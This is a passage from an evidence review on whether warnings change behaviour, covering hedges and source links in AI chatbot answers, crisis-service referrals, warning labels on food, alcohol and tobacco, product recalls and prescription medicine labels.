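To warn users about the answers that need it, a developer needs some sign of which answers are likely to be wrong. One sign is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether users can infer this confidence from an answer's wording. They showed 301 people answers that three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) gave to exam and trivia questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

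The researchers scored these judgments by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The models' confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, but people reading the models' usual explanations scored only about 0.6. The explanations therefore gave readers little of the information in the models' confidence about which answers were wrong. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones.

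In a further experiment, the answers stated that the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", regardless of its actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, to simulate an assistant that hedges accurately. In those cases, people were better at judging which answers were right.

However, their own answers were no more accurate. On the exam questions, participants had to choose an answer after seeing the model's, and most did not know the subject. They accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell from accurate hedges that an answer was shaky, but they didn't know a better one. In the medical trial, by contrast, people could search the web. An accurate hedge about a drug dose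 is therefore likely to help someone who can phone a pharmacist much more than someone who can only guess.

A warning can also describe a type of case that the system often gets wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* with 225 people, who each judged 30 items while spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. Most had help from a mocked-up AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate, though it was right on only 73% of the items. It was especially bad at two types of item in each task, such as very short reviews or two similar kinds of woodpecker. On those items, one group also saw a note about the AI's record, for example that it was 20% accurate for this type of review.

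People who saw the notes were significantly more accurate than people without AI on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images. They were not significantly more accurate overall on any of the three tasks than people who had the AI without the notes. Blanchard and colleagues overstate this result when they write that the notes improved people's use of the AI across three domains.

The notes worked best on the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart on their own, but many accepted the AI's wrong labels unless a note warned them. With the fake reviews, the notes did not significantly help on the items they covered. They could have helped, because if an AI is right only 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, anyone who picks the opposite answer will be right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to overrule the AI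 even when they knew it was probably wrong. A note that told them what to do might have worked better.

Participants also seemed to rely more on the AI when an item had no note. The same may have happened in the medical trial. People who saw impersonal doubt on some answers agreed with 84.7% of the answers without it, slightly more than the 80.9% among people who never saw any doubt. Once some answers carry a warning, people may take the lack of one as a sign that an answer is safe. That helps if the warnings are on the right answers, but it makes an error without a warning more dangerous.

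### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to sources let users check answers they doubt. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 American adults each answered eight hard yes-or-no trivia questions with help from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Each AI answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but had agreed not to search the web themselves.

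| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. The difference between those two effects was significant (p = 0.002), but the increase for right answers was not significant by itself.

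Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one source were right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but opened none, and about 20% for people who had no links. People chose when to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links in the study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not true of every source an AI cites.

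Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, and there were only three, so something else about those questions could explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that polishing an answer until it reads smoothly can remove a useful warning that it is wrong.

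A cue that makes an answer quicker to check may prompt more checking than one that only raises doubt. Suppose, using invented figures, that acting on a wrong answer would waste an hour of someone's time, and they think there is a 5% chance that the answer is wrong. Checking is then worth up to three minutes of their time (5% of 60). If a search takes ten minutes, they will not bother. A hedge that doubles their doubt to 10% raises the limit to six minutes, still less than the search takes. A link that cuts the search to two minutes makes checking worthwhile even at 5%.

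Checking a good source also helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, while suspicion alone can make them less likely to accept either, as it seemed to in Bo and colleagues' jar task. Blanchard and colleagues similarly conclude from the research they reviewed that general warnings had less reliable effects than cues that made checking easier. But the two experiments by Kim's team used different questions and different rules about searching, so they cannot show whether a link works better than a hedge.

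### When real users question an answer

Outside experiments, hedges are only weakly linked to what users type next. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used an AI model to classify replies in about 98,000 real chatbot conversations, most with ChatGPT or other well-known assistants. They looked at 368,644 cases in which the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of these, the user asked for evidence or confirmation (checking) or disputed the answer (challenging), and in the rest the user carried on.

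After the researchers adjusted for factors such as topic and answer length, the ratio of users who checked an answer to users who carried on was 10% higher when the answer contained a hedge. The ratio of users who challenged the answer to users who carried on was 4% higher. When the answer directly suggested verifying it, these ratios were 23% and 24% higher, respectively. The type of task and the stage of the conversation predicted users' reactions better than the features of the answer did, though neither predicted them well.

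These links may not be causal. An assistant probably hedges more on hard or disputed topics, where users would question the answer more anyway. The records can also miss the most important effect, because the study counts a user who reads a hedge, phones a pharmacist and then changes the subject as having carried on. The study does show that hedges in everyday use are not followed by a large number of questions to the chatbot.

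Users also had few easy ways to check the answers. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The real gap is probably smaller, because Biswas and Lin found signs that the saved records had lost some sources, and their method for detecting appeals to authority also produced false matches. Even so, an answer that mentions "research" without a link gives readers a reason to believe it but no quick way to check it.

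### Advice to get help

Acting on a referral takes more effort than acting on a hedge, because people have to phone someone, make an appointment or travel. They may also have reasons for not wanting to. The most relevant trials come from services for people in a mental health crisis.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports a trial on Koko, an app where people post about their problems and other users reply. Software and human moderators flagged 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app showed all of them a list of services such as a suicide helpline. It then asked about half of them, chosen at random, how likely they were to use the list, and only 22% answered "very likely".

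The others saw a menu of reasons for holding back, and could pick theirs and read a short reply. For example, someone who feared that a call would bring the police read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases. Several hours later, the app asked users in both groups whether they had tried any of the services. Reported use was 23% higher among those who had been offered the menu.

That is encouraging, but only 41% of users answered the later questions, and those who did not were slightly more likely to be at high risk. Morris is also a co-founder of Koko. Oddly, among users who had told the app it was wrong to flag them, 41% of those who answered later said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these users had denied a real crisis. Some of the later reports may instead have been untrue, which would also weaken the main result.

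A Dutch trial modelled on this one recorded clicks and found no benefit. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited visitors to the national helpline's website who scored high on a test for suicidal thoughts but were not very likely to contact the helpline. The researchers asked all of them what was holding them back. Half then read a message about their own reason, with quotes from counsellors and someone who had sought help, while the other half read the site's general advice.

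Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those given the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those given the general advice. The difference could easily be due to chance. The tailored message did make people rate themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later, so it would have seemed to work if the trial had measured only intentions.

The number of clicks in both groups may be the more useful finding. On the ordinary website, fewer than 10% of people who take the test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In the trial, about a third of those who finished did so, even though Van der Burgt and colleagues had excluded the people keenest to call. The trial ended with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". The volunteers may have differed from other visitors, so this is only a hint, but it fits the evidence on sources that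 people may be more willing to act when the next step is one click away.

Everyone in both trials received some form of referral, so the trials tested what to add to a referral and do not show how many people would have sought help without one. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, noted that many social media platforms automatically show crisis hotlines to users who search for or post about suicide, but that little research had examined whether young people use the hotlines.

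Many people do not follow up a referral even when it comes from a trained person. In *National suicide prevention lifeline*, Gould, Munfakh and colleagues interviewed people who had called the main American crisis line. About half of those referred to mental health care went on to use it. A later review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, puts the figure at 44% and lists people's attitudes and the cost of care among the main obstacles. These people had already called and spoken to a counsellor, so a line at the end of a chatbot's answer would probably persuade fewer people.

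For ordinary medical problems, the difficulty may start before the user decides whether to seek care. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and others in which members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios with an AI model and decided where to seek care. They chose correctly less often than the models did when tested alone, and no more often than people who used their normal sources of information. Good advice was getting lost during the conversation. Nearly all health answers from current assistants already advise users to see a professional, so adding more of this advice seems unlikely to fix the problem.

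### Teaching people which questions are risky

Another approach is to warn people before they ask. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested short lessons about asking ChatGPT health questions. They analysed results from 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had no university education. Before answering, one group watched an animation, another saw images with the same messages, and a control group saw neither.

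Participants then rated, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"), whether they would use ChatGPT in seven situations. For riskier questions, such as whether their symptoms meant they should see a doctor, the average rating was 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. For safer questions, such as what a blood test measures, the average was about 3.9 in all three groups.

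Participants became more wary of the questions the lesson had warned them about and stayed just as willing to ask the others, although their overall trust in ChatGPT fell too. A general reminder doesn't seem to produce this kind of selective caution. But Ayre and colleagues measured only what people intended to do. They acknowledge that intentions may not turn into behaviour, and in the Dutch trial people's intentions did not. The researchers also required participants to spend a set time on the lesson, a requirement that people scrolling through social media wouldn't face.

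What people do instead also matters. Someone with chest pain is better off calling a doctor than asking ChatGPT, but may be worse off if they just wait for the pain to pass. Asking people whether they intend to use ChatGPT doesn't show which they would do. The lesson will also need updating, because the researchers wrote its messages in late 2023 and early 2024, and the questions that are risky to ask an AI change as models improve.

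### Warnings about a named danger

The hedges, notes and sources in these experiments all concern whether an answer is right. A warning that ibuprofen and warfarin can together cause serious bleeding, by contrast, is meant to keep the reader from taking the ibuprofen, and it matters most when the answer is right. How often people agree with an AI is therefore a poor measure of whether such a warning works.

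No trial seems to have put a warning that names a specific danger in an AI answer and measured what people then did. None of the 18 studies in the review by Blanchard and colleagues tested such a warning, but the review was about how people deal with AI errors, so it could have missed a trial concerned with physical danger. For now, the case for these warnings in AI answers rests on evidence about warnings on products, medicines, computer screens and workplace walls.

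## Do warnings on products change what people buy and do?

Warnings on products change behaviour in experiments, but real purchases seem to change less than imaginary ones, and it is unclear how much of the effect lasts in ordinary shops and homes. Warnings appear to work best when people can keep using the product and only have to be more careful with it.

For decades, researchers disagreed about whether product warnings worked. Early sceptics found no scientific evidence that a label had made any product measurably safer. Andrews (2011), in *Warnings and Disclosures*, a chapter in a US Food and Drug Administration guide, treats the claims that people often ignore warnings or do the opposite as common misperceptions. Andrews cites a meta-analysis by Cox and others (1997), which covered 79 experimental conditions across 15 studies. In that analysis, warnings increased safe behaviour among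 both students and other adults, although compliance varied widely and warnings backfired in a few studies.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. An experiment with a few dozen people can show that more of them put on gloves after reading a label. To show that fewer people get burned, researchers need accident records from a very large number of users and a way to separate the label's effect from other changes over the same period.

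### Cutting down and using safely

A warning's effect depends on its purpose, according to *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), a meta-analysis of 243 results from 66 articles. Some labels, like those on cigarettes, are meant to make people cut down or stop. Others explain how to use a product safely, for example by wearing gloves.

The meta-analysis gives effects as correlations (r), where 0 means that the warning label made no difference. If half the people in a study see a warning and half of all participants act safely, r equals the difference between the two groups in the share who act safely. In that case, an r of .18 means that 59% of the warned group acted safely, compared with 41% of the others.

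| What researchers measured | Labels for cutting down or stopping (r) | Labels for safe use (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | .32 | .35 |
| Comprehension | .37 | .29 |
| Recall | .31 | .32 |
| Judgment | .22 | .21 |
| Behaviour | .18 | .39 |

The effect of labels about cutting down mostly shrinks from one step to the next, as the C-HIP model would predict. But labels about safe use affect behaviour more than they affect any earlier step. That could not happen if the same people went through every step in order. Part of the explanation may be that different studies measured different steps.

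But the two kinds of label had almost the same effect on people's judgments, and differed mainly in how they affected what people did next. Someone who has bought drain cleaner can put on gloves without changing their mind about the product, whereas a smoker who fully accepts the warning still has to give up cigarettes. Whether people follow a warning may therefore depend more on how hard it is to follow than on how convincing it is.

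### Real and imaginary shopping

Many newer experiments test labels meant to put people off something they enjoy. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of health warning labels on selection and consumption of food*, reviewed 14 randomised trials of health warnings on food, soft drinks and alcohol, with 13,725 participants. A typical label stated that drinks with added sugar contribute to obesity, diabetes and tooth decay. In the nine trials the researchers could combine, people were 26% less likely to choose a product when it carried a warning. If 50 people in 100 would normally pick the sugary drink, about 37 would pick it with the label.

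Most of those choices had little at stake. Only four of the 11 trials that measured choice gave people money to spend, and only two of those four are among the nine behind the 26% figure. Warnings reduced purchases in two of the four trials and made no significant difference in the third. The fourth, on energy drinks, suggested that labels might influence adolescents but not adults.

Warnings reduced the choice of a product by 30% in online trials, where people saw images, but by only 10% in laboratories with physical products. The laboratory figure comes from three trials, and the true effect could be anything from a 24% reduction to a 7% increase. In five of the online trials, people also saw an enlarged copy of the label next to the product, which supermarket shoppers would not see. Clarke and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on choice as low.

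*Sugary drink warnings* (Grummon and Hall, 2020) combined 23 experiments, with 16,241 participants in total, and found a similar gap. It measured effects in standard deviations (d).

| Outcome | Effect of a warning (d) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a label | 0.83 | 1,840 |
| Thinking about the drink's health effects | 0.65 | 2,543 |
| Intending to buy or drink it | −0.30 | 7,118 |
| Hypothetical purchases | −0.32 | 7,681 |
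| Real purchases | −0.17 | 1,407 |

An effect of −0.17 means that the average person who saw a warning bought less than about 57% of people who saw no warning. For hypothetical purchases, the figure is about 63%. More than five times as many people were studied for hypothetical purchases as for real ones, so headlines about "purchases" in this field are often about hypothetical ones.

The true gap could be smaller than it looks, because the two figures come from different studies and their ranges of uncertainty overlap. The review by Clarke and colleagues is only partly independent support, since the two reviews share some trials. Still, one would expect warnings to change real purchases less than choices on a screen, because someone ticking a box isn't thirsty and gives up nothing by turning down a cola.

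Habit may also limit the effect of warnings. In *How does habit strength affect reactions to warning labels?*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave 1,200 people in five Chinese cities another hypothetical choice between drinks, with or without a health warning on the sugary ones. Overall, the warning made people less likely to choose sugary drinks. When the researchers split people by how often they drank fizzy drinks, the effect was significant only in the middle group, who drank them one to six times a week.

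Only 101 people in the study drank fizzy drinks every day, too few to detect a modest effect, so the study doesn't show that warnings do nothing for the heaviest drinkers. The result for light drinkers is more informative because there were 424 of them. Perhaps many had already decided to limit sugar and were doing what the label advised anyway.

*Impact of Five Types of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels on Consumer Behavior* (Guo, Ning and Mustafa, 2024) also found mixed results across seven studies of warning labels that covered young adults. Six were trials that used virtual shopping.

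### Pictures and words

Warnings with pictures probably work better than text alone, though the evidence outside tobacco is limited. In the trials that Clarke and colleagues combined, labels with a picture reduced the choice of a product by 35% and text-only labels by 21%, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.08). Only one of the five picture comparisons used physical products, and in that trial a photograph of rotting teeth on sugary drinks did not reduce how many people chose them. In a later experiment by Hall and others, which Ding and colleagues describe, picture warnings did make parents less likely to buy sugary drinks for their children.

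In one laboratory trial in the review, students drank alcopops more slowly when the label warned of fatal liver cancer, whether or not it also showed a diseased liver. None of the 14 trials measured how much people ate or drank.

The evidence for picture warnings is much stronger for cigarettes. Clarke and colleagues note that 118 countries, with 58% of the world's population, had adopted them on tobacco. Research on cigarette packs has found pictures more effective than text and has linked stronger warnings to less smoking and more attempts to quit. Pictures seem to work partly by provoking fear or disgust and by making smokers think about the harm. However, governments that strengthen warnings often raise taxes or restrict smoking around the same time, so it is hard to isolate the warnings' effect in studies of whole countries.

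Warnings without pictures also seem to work better when they name the harm. In hypothetical purchases, Grummon and Hall found that health warnings, such as "Beverages with added sugar contribute to obesity", had about twice the effect of content warnings, such as "High in sugar" (−0.35 compared with −0.18). Readers of the second label have to work out why sugar matters. Only two studies tested content warnings, so the ratio is uncertain.

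Research on vaping has found similar results. UNC Hussman's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* describes a meta-analysis in which warnings about health harms were more effective than warnings about addiction on most measures, including people's intention to quit. The warnings also did not create the false belief that e-cigarettes are more harmful than cigarettes, a belief that might lead someone to go back to smoking.

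### Labels in everyday life

No one has convincingly shown whether warning labels reduce how much a population drinks. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* (Guindon, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 11 reviews that covered alcohol warnings and concluded that the evidence, which came from only 11 separate studies of drinking, was too limited to settle the matter. One of those reviews, from 2009, reported that mandatory warnings were associated with changes in people's intentions but not in their drinking, though it relied on an earlier review of three studies.

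Andrews reports that six months after warning labels appeared on alcohol in the United States, drinking fell slightly but significantly among pregnant women who were already light drinkers. The label may not have caused the whole drop, because pregnant women could have heard the same message from doctors and the news. The label also had a good chance of working in this case, because the danger was specific and lasted a few months, and these women had little drinking to give up.

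Some other policies have better evidence than warning labels do. Guindon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which banning alcohol sales on one day of the week was associated with 3.6% less drinking. A ban affects everyone who wants to buy alcohol that day, including people who wouldn't read a label or act on it.

The experiments on alcohol labels suggest a much larger effect than that. In the trials that Clarke and colleagues combined, people were 24% less likely to choose an alcoholic drink when it carried a warning. If mandatory labels had reduced drinking by nearly as much, even weak studies would probably have detected it. Several differences between the trials and everyday life could explain the gap.

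Andrews reports that people notice an alcohol warning more when it is larger, stands apart from other text and isn't crowded with letters. Printed labels often fall short on all three, whereas some of the online trials enlarged the warnings. Participants also had no time to get used to the labels, because every trial in both reviews measured responses after a single session.

The wording often differs as well. Some experimental labels bluntly linked alcohol to cancer, a connection that people who have read a vaguer warning for years may never have made. Labels may also persuade the heaviest drinkers least, since frequent drinkers find alcohol warnings less believable than occasional drinkers do, according to Andrews.

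How often people handle the package could explain some of the difference between tobacco and alcohol. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day takes out the pack about 20 times, often just before lighting up. A person who orders a beer in a bar may never see a label. Frequent contact gives a warning more chances to work, but it also makes people more likely to stop noticing it.

### Following instructions

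Getting people to use a product safely is easier, but the position of the warning still matters. Pobojewski's *Product warning labels* describes experiments in which J. Paul Frantz, an engineering doctoral student at the University of Michigan, studied how 80 undergraduates used a drain cleaner and a wood sealant. Frantz concluded that people are more likely to filter out warnings printed separately from the directions. Someone who wants to clear a drain reads the directions to find out how much to pour, and will see "put on gloves" if it is one of the steps. A separate box headed "Caution" is easier to skip because they can clear the drain without reading it.

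Explicit wording helps here too. *On-product Warnings as Reminders*, Smith's master's thesis supervised by Wogalter, tested whether a label on a product could remind people of warnings they had read in its manual. People followed the manual's warnings more often when the label spelled out the danger than when it was general. Andrews reports that people also understand specific information better than general advice such as "read the label" or "consult your doctor", though making a warning much longer to be specific can undo the benefit.

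Good instructions don't always change what people do. Heiden Associates' *Recall Effectiveness Research* (2003), a review for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, cites a study of products such as paint stripper that contained methylene chloride, which can cause cancer. Label warnings did not change how the overwhelming majority of people intended to use or dispose of the products.

When a warning requires more effort, as in a product recall, many people hear it but don't act on it. The same review describes a survey of American hair-dryer owners after manufacturers recalled models lined with asbestos. About 85% of owners knew about the problem, but only 44% of those who knew, or about 37% of all owners, had checked their own dryer.

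About a fifth of those who checked found asbestos, and 85% of that group stopped using the dryer. Of the 27 people who stopped, only five used the remedy the recall offered, while nine threw the dryer away and 13 kept it without using it. Counting only repairs would have made the recall look like a failure, even though most people who found asbestos had removed the danger. The recall failed more often at an earlier step, with people who knew about the asbestos but never checked their dryers.

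Contacting owners directly may lead more of them to check a recalled product. In a recall of gas water heaters, 57% of owners who had heard about it only through the media checked their heater, compared with 74% of those who also received a letter from the manufacturer. The survey did not assign letters at random, and the second group had received at least two messages, so the letter may not explain the whole difference. Still, a letter, unlike a news report, suggests to owners that the problem could be in their own house.

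According to Heiden Associates, few people use repairs because they are too much trouble. For example, posting a cheap hair dryer to the manufacturer is more trouble than buying a new one. Andrews reports a meta-analysis by Argo and Main (2004) that seems to contradict this, in which people complied more with warnings when complying was more burdensome. One possible reason is that demanding precautions tend to come with products that people already think are dangerous. Wearing a respirator is a nuisance, but people told to wear one may suspect that the fumes are dangerous.

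### From products to advice

Research on persuasion offers a closer parallel to a general reminder, because it tests warnings about messages rather than objects. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) describes an earlier meta-analysis by Benoit of 12 studies in which researchers warned some people that they were about to receive a persuasive message. Those people were less persuaded than people who got no warning, with an average correlation of .18, which happens to match the effect on behaviour of labels about cutting down.

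The warning "AI can make mistakes" may not have the same effect. People in those studies learned that a persuasive appeal was coming, which gave them a reason to resist. A chatbot user has asked for the answer and usually has no reason to think the assistant is trying to persuade them. The studies also measured attitudes rather than behaviour. When Spearing and colleagues tested ChatGPT's standard warning, readers who saw it were about as persuaded as those who did not.

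Getting people to resist advice is also a poor goal when the advice is usually right. Researchers who test labels on cigarettes or cola can count every lost sale as a success, because almost everyone is better off consuming less of these products. But the 26% reduction that Clarke and colleagues found would be alarming if it were a drop in the number of people following correct instructions about their medicine.

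Specific warnings in AI answers are more like product labels, but how similar they are depends on the question. If someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin, the warning about bleeding is the answer. They are looking for it, so they are less likely to overlook it than the small print on a wine bottle. They also benefit from following it, and can ask for a safer painkiller. This makes the warning closer to an instruction for safe use than to advice to give up something they enjoy.

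Someone who asks an AI assistant how to unblock a sink hasn't asked about danger. Frantz's experiments suggest that the warning should go in the steps, so that "open a window and put on gloves" comes before "pour in the cleaner". The assistant can also ask what the person has already poured down the drain, which a printed label can't do.

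## Do leaflets and labels change how people take medicines?

Leaflets and labels can teach people about their medicines, especially when the wording is clear, but there is little evidence that warnings make people take medicines more safely. Warnings can also do harm. Some people blame a medicine for symptoms it didn't cause, and others may go without a treatment that would have helped them. Medicines are therefore a closer parallel to health advice than cigarettes or sugary drinks are.

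### Finding the warning in the leaflet

Many patients don't read the leaflets that come with their medicines. *Misunderstanding of prescription drug warning labels among patients with low literacy* (Wolf, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reports interviews with 74 patients at a public clinic in Louisiana who read at or below the level of an American sixth-grader (about age 11 or 12). Only 28.7% said they read the leaflets that came with their prescriptions. Better readers may read them more often, but probably not every time. *Written information about individual medicines for consumers* (Nicolson, Knapp and colleagues, 2009) cites research in which most patients did not reread a medicine's leaflet after their first prescription.

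People who do open the leaflet can have trouble finding what they need. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of leaflets and labels that regulators require or recommend. In one study, people who searched three leaflets that met European rules found only 75% of the topics, but understood about 90% of what they found. About a third of the information therefore didn't reach them, mostly because they couldn't find it.

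Better design helps people understand leaflets, though not enough. Another study in the review gave one group of 20 people a leaflet in the European Commission's format and gave a similar group a version based on principles of information design. The researchers wanted at least 16 people in each group to get each of 15 key points right. The official format met that target on three points and the alternative on eight.

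Patients may overestimate how well they understand medicine leaflets. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires leaflets called Medication Guides for some prescription drugs. Yang and colleagues describe a study in which the audited guides averaged 1,923 words and 449 patients scored an average of 52.7% on a test of what the guides said. Yet in a national survey, 87% of people who remembered receiving a guide rated it average or better for ease of understanding. The two studies involved different people, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any study that only asks readers whether a warning was clear.

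Shorter leaflets may teach people more. Nicolson and colleagues describe a trial of women taking the contraceptive pill, in which 33% of those given a one-off summary answered all the questions correctly, compared with 24% given a full leaflet and 19% given neither. Only the summary group did significantly better than the group given neither.

Two reviews of how much leaflets teach people differ mostly in emphasis, since the second grew out of the first and shares several of its researchers. In *A systematic review of quantitative and qualitative research*, Raynor, Blenkinsopp and colleagues (2007) concluded that most people did not value the leaflets they received and that leaflets usually failed to increase knowledge. Nicolson and colleagues, in the second review, were slightly more hopeful. Of the 12 trials they used to compare knowledge with and without written information, six found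 a significant improvement, three found none and three had mixed results.

Someone who asks an AI assistant about taking ibuprofen with warfarin can avoid much of this searching. But someone who asks only how much ibuprofen to take for a sore back will not learn about the interaction unless the assistant mentions it.

### Misreading the sticker

American pharmacists also put small coloured stickers on medicine bottles, with warnings such as "Do not drink alcoholic beverages when taking this medication." These should be harder to miss than a leaflet. In *Quantifying Age-Related Differences in Information Processing Behaviors When Viewing Prescription Drug Labels* (Sundar, Becker and colleagues, 2012), 32 people handled five bottles, each with one sticker, while a device tracked their eyes. Half looked at all five stickers and 22% looked at none, according to Medical Xpress (2012).

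People in their twenties had about a 92% chance of looking at a sticker, compared with 54% for those over 50, who took far more medicines. The stickers' colour made no detectable difference. Nearly everyone looked at the pharmacy's main white label, which suggests that important warnings should go there, next to the other directions. Frantz's experiments with drain cleaner also supported putting warnings with the directions.

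People who read a sticker may still misunderstand it. In *Low Literacy Impairs Comprehension of Prescription Drug Warning Labels*, Davis, Wolf and colleagues (2006) showed eight common stickers to 251 patients at the Louisiana clinic and asked what each one meant. The table shows the share who explained five of them correctly, by reading level.

| Sticker | Sixth grade or below | Seventh to eighth grade | Ninth grade or above |
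|---|---|---|---|
| Take with food | 78.4% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Do not chew or crush, swallow whole | 46.0% | 84.6% | 77.8% |
| For external use only | 8.1% | 64.1% | 77.8% |
| Avoid prolonged or excessive exposure to sunlight (shortened) | 4.1% | 35.9% | 35.4% |
| Do not take dairy products, antacids, or iron preparations within 1 hour of this medication | 0.0% | 6.4% | 14.1% |

An answer had to cover every part of the message, so a patient who understood that milk was a problem but left out iron tablets got no credit. This scoring may make patients' understanding of the longest stickers look worse than it is in practice. But it doesn't explain why patients had trouble with "For external use only", which has four words and scored at a first-grade reading level.

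Wolf and colleagues' 74 patients were the weakest readers from this same group. Some thought the "external" sticker told them to use extreme caution, apparently because they read the word as "extreme". Others relied on the sticker's picture and thought it meant "radioactive" or "take anywhere". The sunlight warning was also taken to mean that the medicine itself should stay out of the sun. Most dangerously, some thought "Do not chew or crush, swallow whole" meant that they should chew the pill. For some blood pressure drugs, chewing can release too much of the dose at once.

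A better version of the skin warning is "Use only on your skin." Northwestern University's *Researchers Simplify Prescription Bottle Warnings* (2010) describes a study that tested this and eight other rewritten stickers with 500 patients. Patients correctly interpreted 80% of the standard stickers, 91% of the rewritten ones, and 92% of those that also had new pictures. These are averages across all nine stickers, so the gain for the skin warning alone may have been larger or smaller than 11 points. The new pictures mainly helped people with low health literacy.

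"Use only on your skin" tells people what to do more directly than "for external use only". The same approach could improve the sunlight warning. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a study of 85 adults, recommends replacing "prolonged or excessive exposure" with "limit your time in the sun".

Patients who can repeat an instruction may still be unable to follow it. In another study by Davis, Wolf and others, 70.7% of patients with low literacy could correctly state the instruction "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", but only 34.7% could show how many pills to take in a day. Wolf told Patient Care Online that the most common mistake was to take two pills instead of four (*Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients*). Researchers who ask users to repeat an AI assistant's warning could therefore overestimate how many would act on it correctly.

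### From the label to the dose

There is less evidence on what patients do at home. Nicolson and colleagues' review included six trials that examined whether patients took their medicine as instructed. In three of them, people given written information did so more often, although one of the three reported no statistical test. Researchers in these three trials counted leftover tablets, interviewed patients or used psychiatrists' ratings. A trial that measured the drug in patients' blood found no difference.

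The blood test deserves more weight than the other measures, because a patient can throw away tablets before a count or tell a doctor what the doctor hopes to hear. But the trials covered different drugs and leaflets, so the measurement method may not explain the whole difference. Most of the trials in the review were also of poor quality or badly reported. Raynor and colleagues found no robust evidence that leaflets affected adherence.

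Newer research has not settled whether leaflets and labels change how people take medicines. In their review, Yang and colleagues found no study that directly showed that changing leaflets or labels had reduced medication errors, harmful reactions, hospital admissions or deaths. In one trial with 1,397 adults, two one-page leaflets were easier to understand than a four-page Medication Guide, but people made no better decisions when they had to apply the information.

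People may also understand each step of an instruction without putting the steps together. Yang and colleagues describe a test of a label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, with 710 people. About 98% understood that they should give the first dose and 90% that they should call emergency services immediately, but only 81% got the whole sequence right. An average score across the steps would have hidden the most important failure, giving naloxone without calling for help, which may leave the patient in danger.

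The evidence on behaviour is more encouraging for clearer dosing instructions. *Capsule Commentary on Wolf et al* (Smieliauskas, 2016) describes a randomised trial of 845 people with type 2 diabetes who took at least two kinds of pill. Some got standard labels, such as "take 1 tablet twice daily", and others got labels that named the times of day, such as morning and bedtime. AHRQ's *A patient-centered prescription drug label to promote appropriate medication use and adherence* (2017) reports that the new labels improved understanding and adherence among patients with limited literacy and complicated drug schedules.

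That result does not establish a benefit for every patient, and the participants knew which label they had. The labels explained how to take a useful drug, so the trial does not show that a warning would prevent harm. Drug Topics' *Can Patient-Centered Prescription Labels Increase Medication Adherence?* (2023) reports a later study that also found better adherence with redesigned labels across several drug classes.

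Electronic leaflets could let patients search the text, enlarge it or listen to it, but hardly anyone has tested whether they work better than paper. Nicolson and colleagues found no trials of online medicine information when they searched in 2007. Yang and colleagues, who searched in July 2026, found little direct evidence comparing electronic leaflets with paper. They recommend a short printed leaflet along with a digital version, partly because some patients don't have a smartphone or a reliable connection.

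### How a warning can cause side effects

A warning can produce the symptom it describes. This is called the nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of the placebo effect, in which a person has a side effect caused by expecting it rather than by the drug. Finasteride, a treatment for hair loss and enlarged prostates, is a common example because its possible side effects include sexual problems, which worry can also cause. *Controversy*, an article on hair-loss treatments, reports that about 2% of men taking the drug have these side effects and attributes half of the cases to nocebo.

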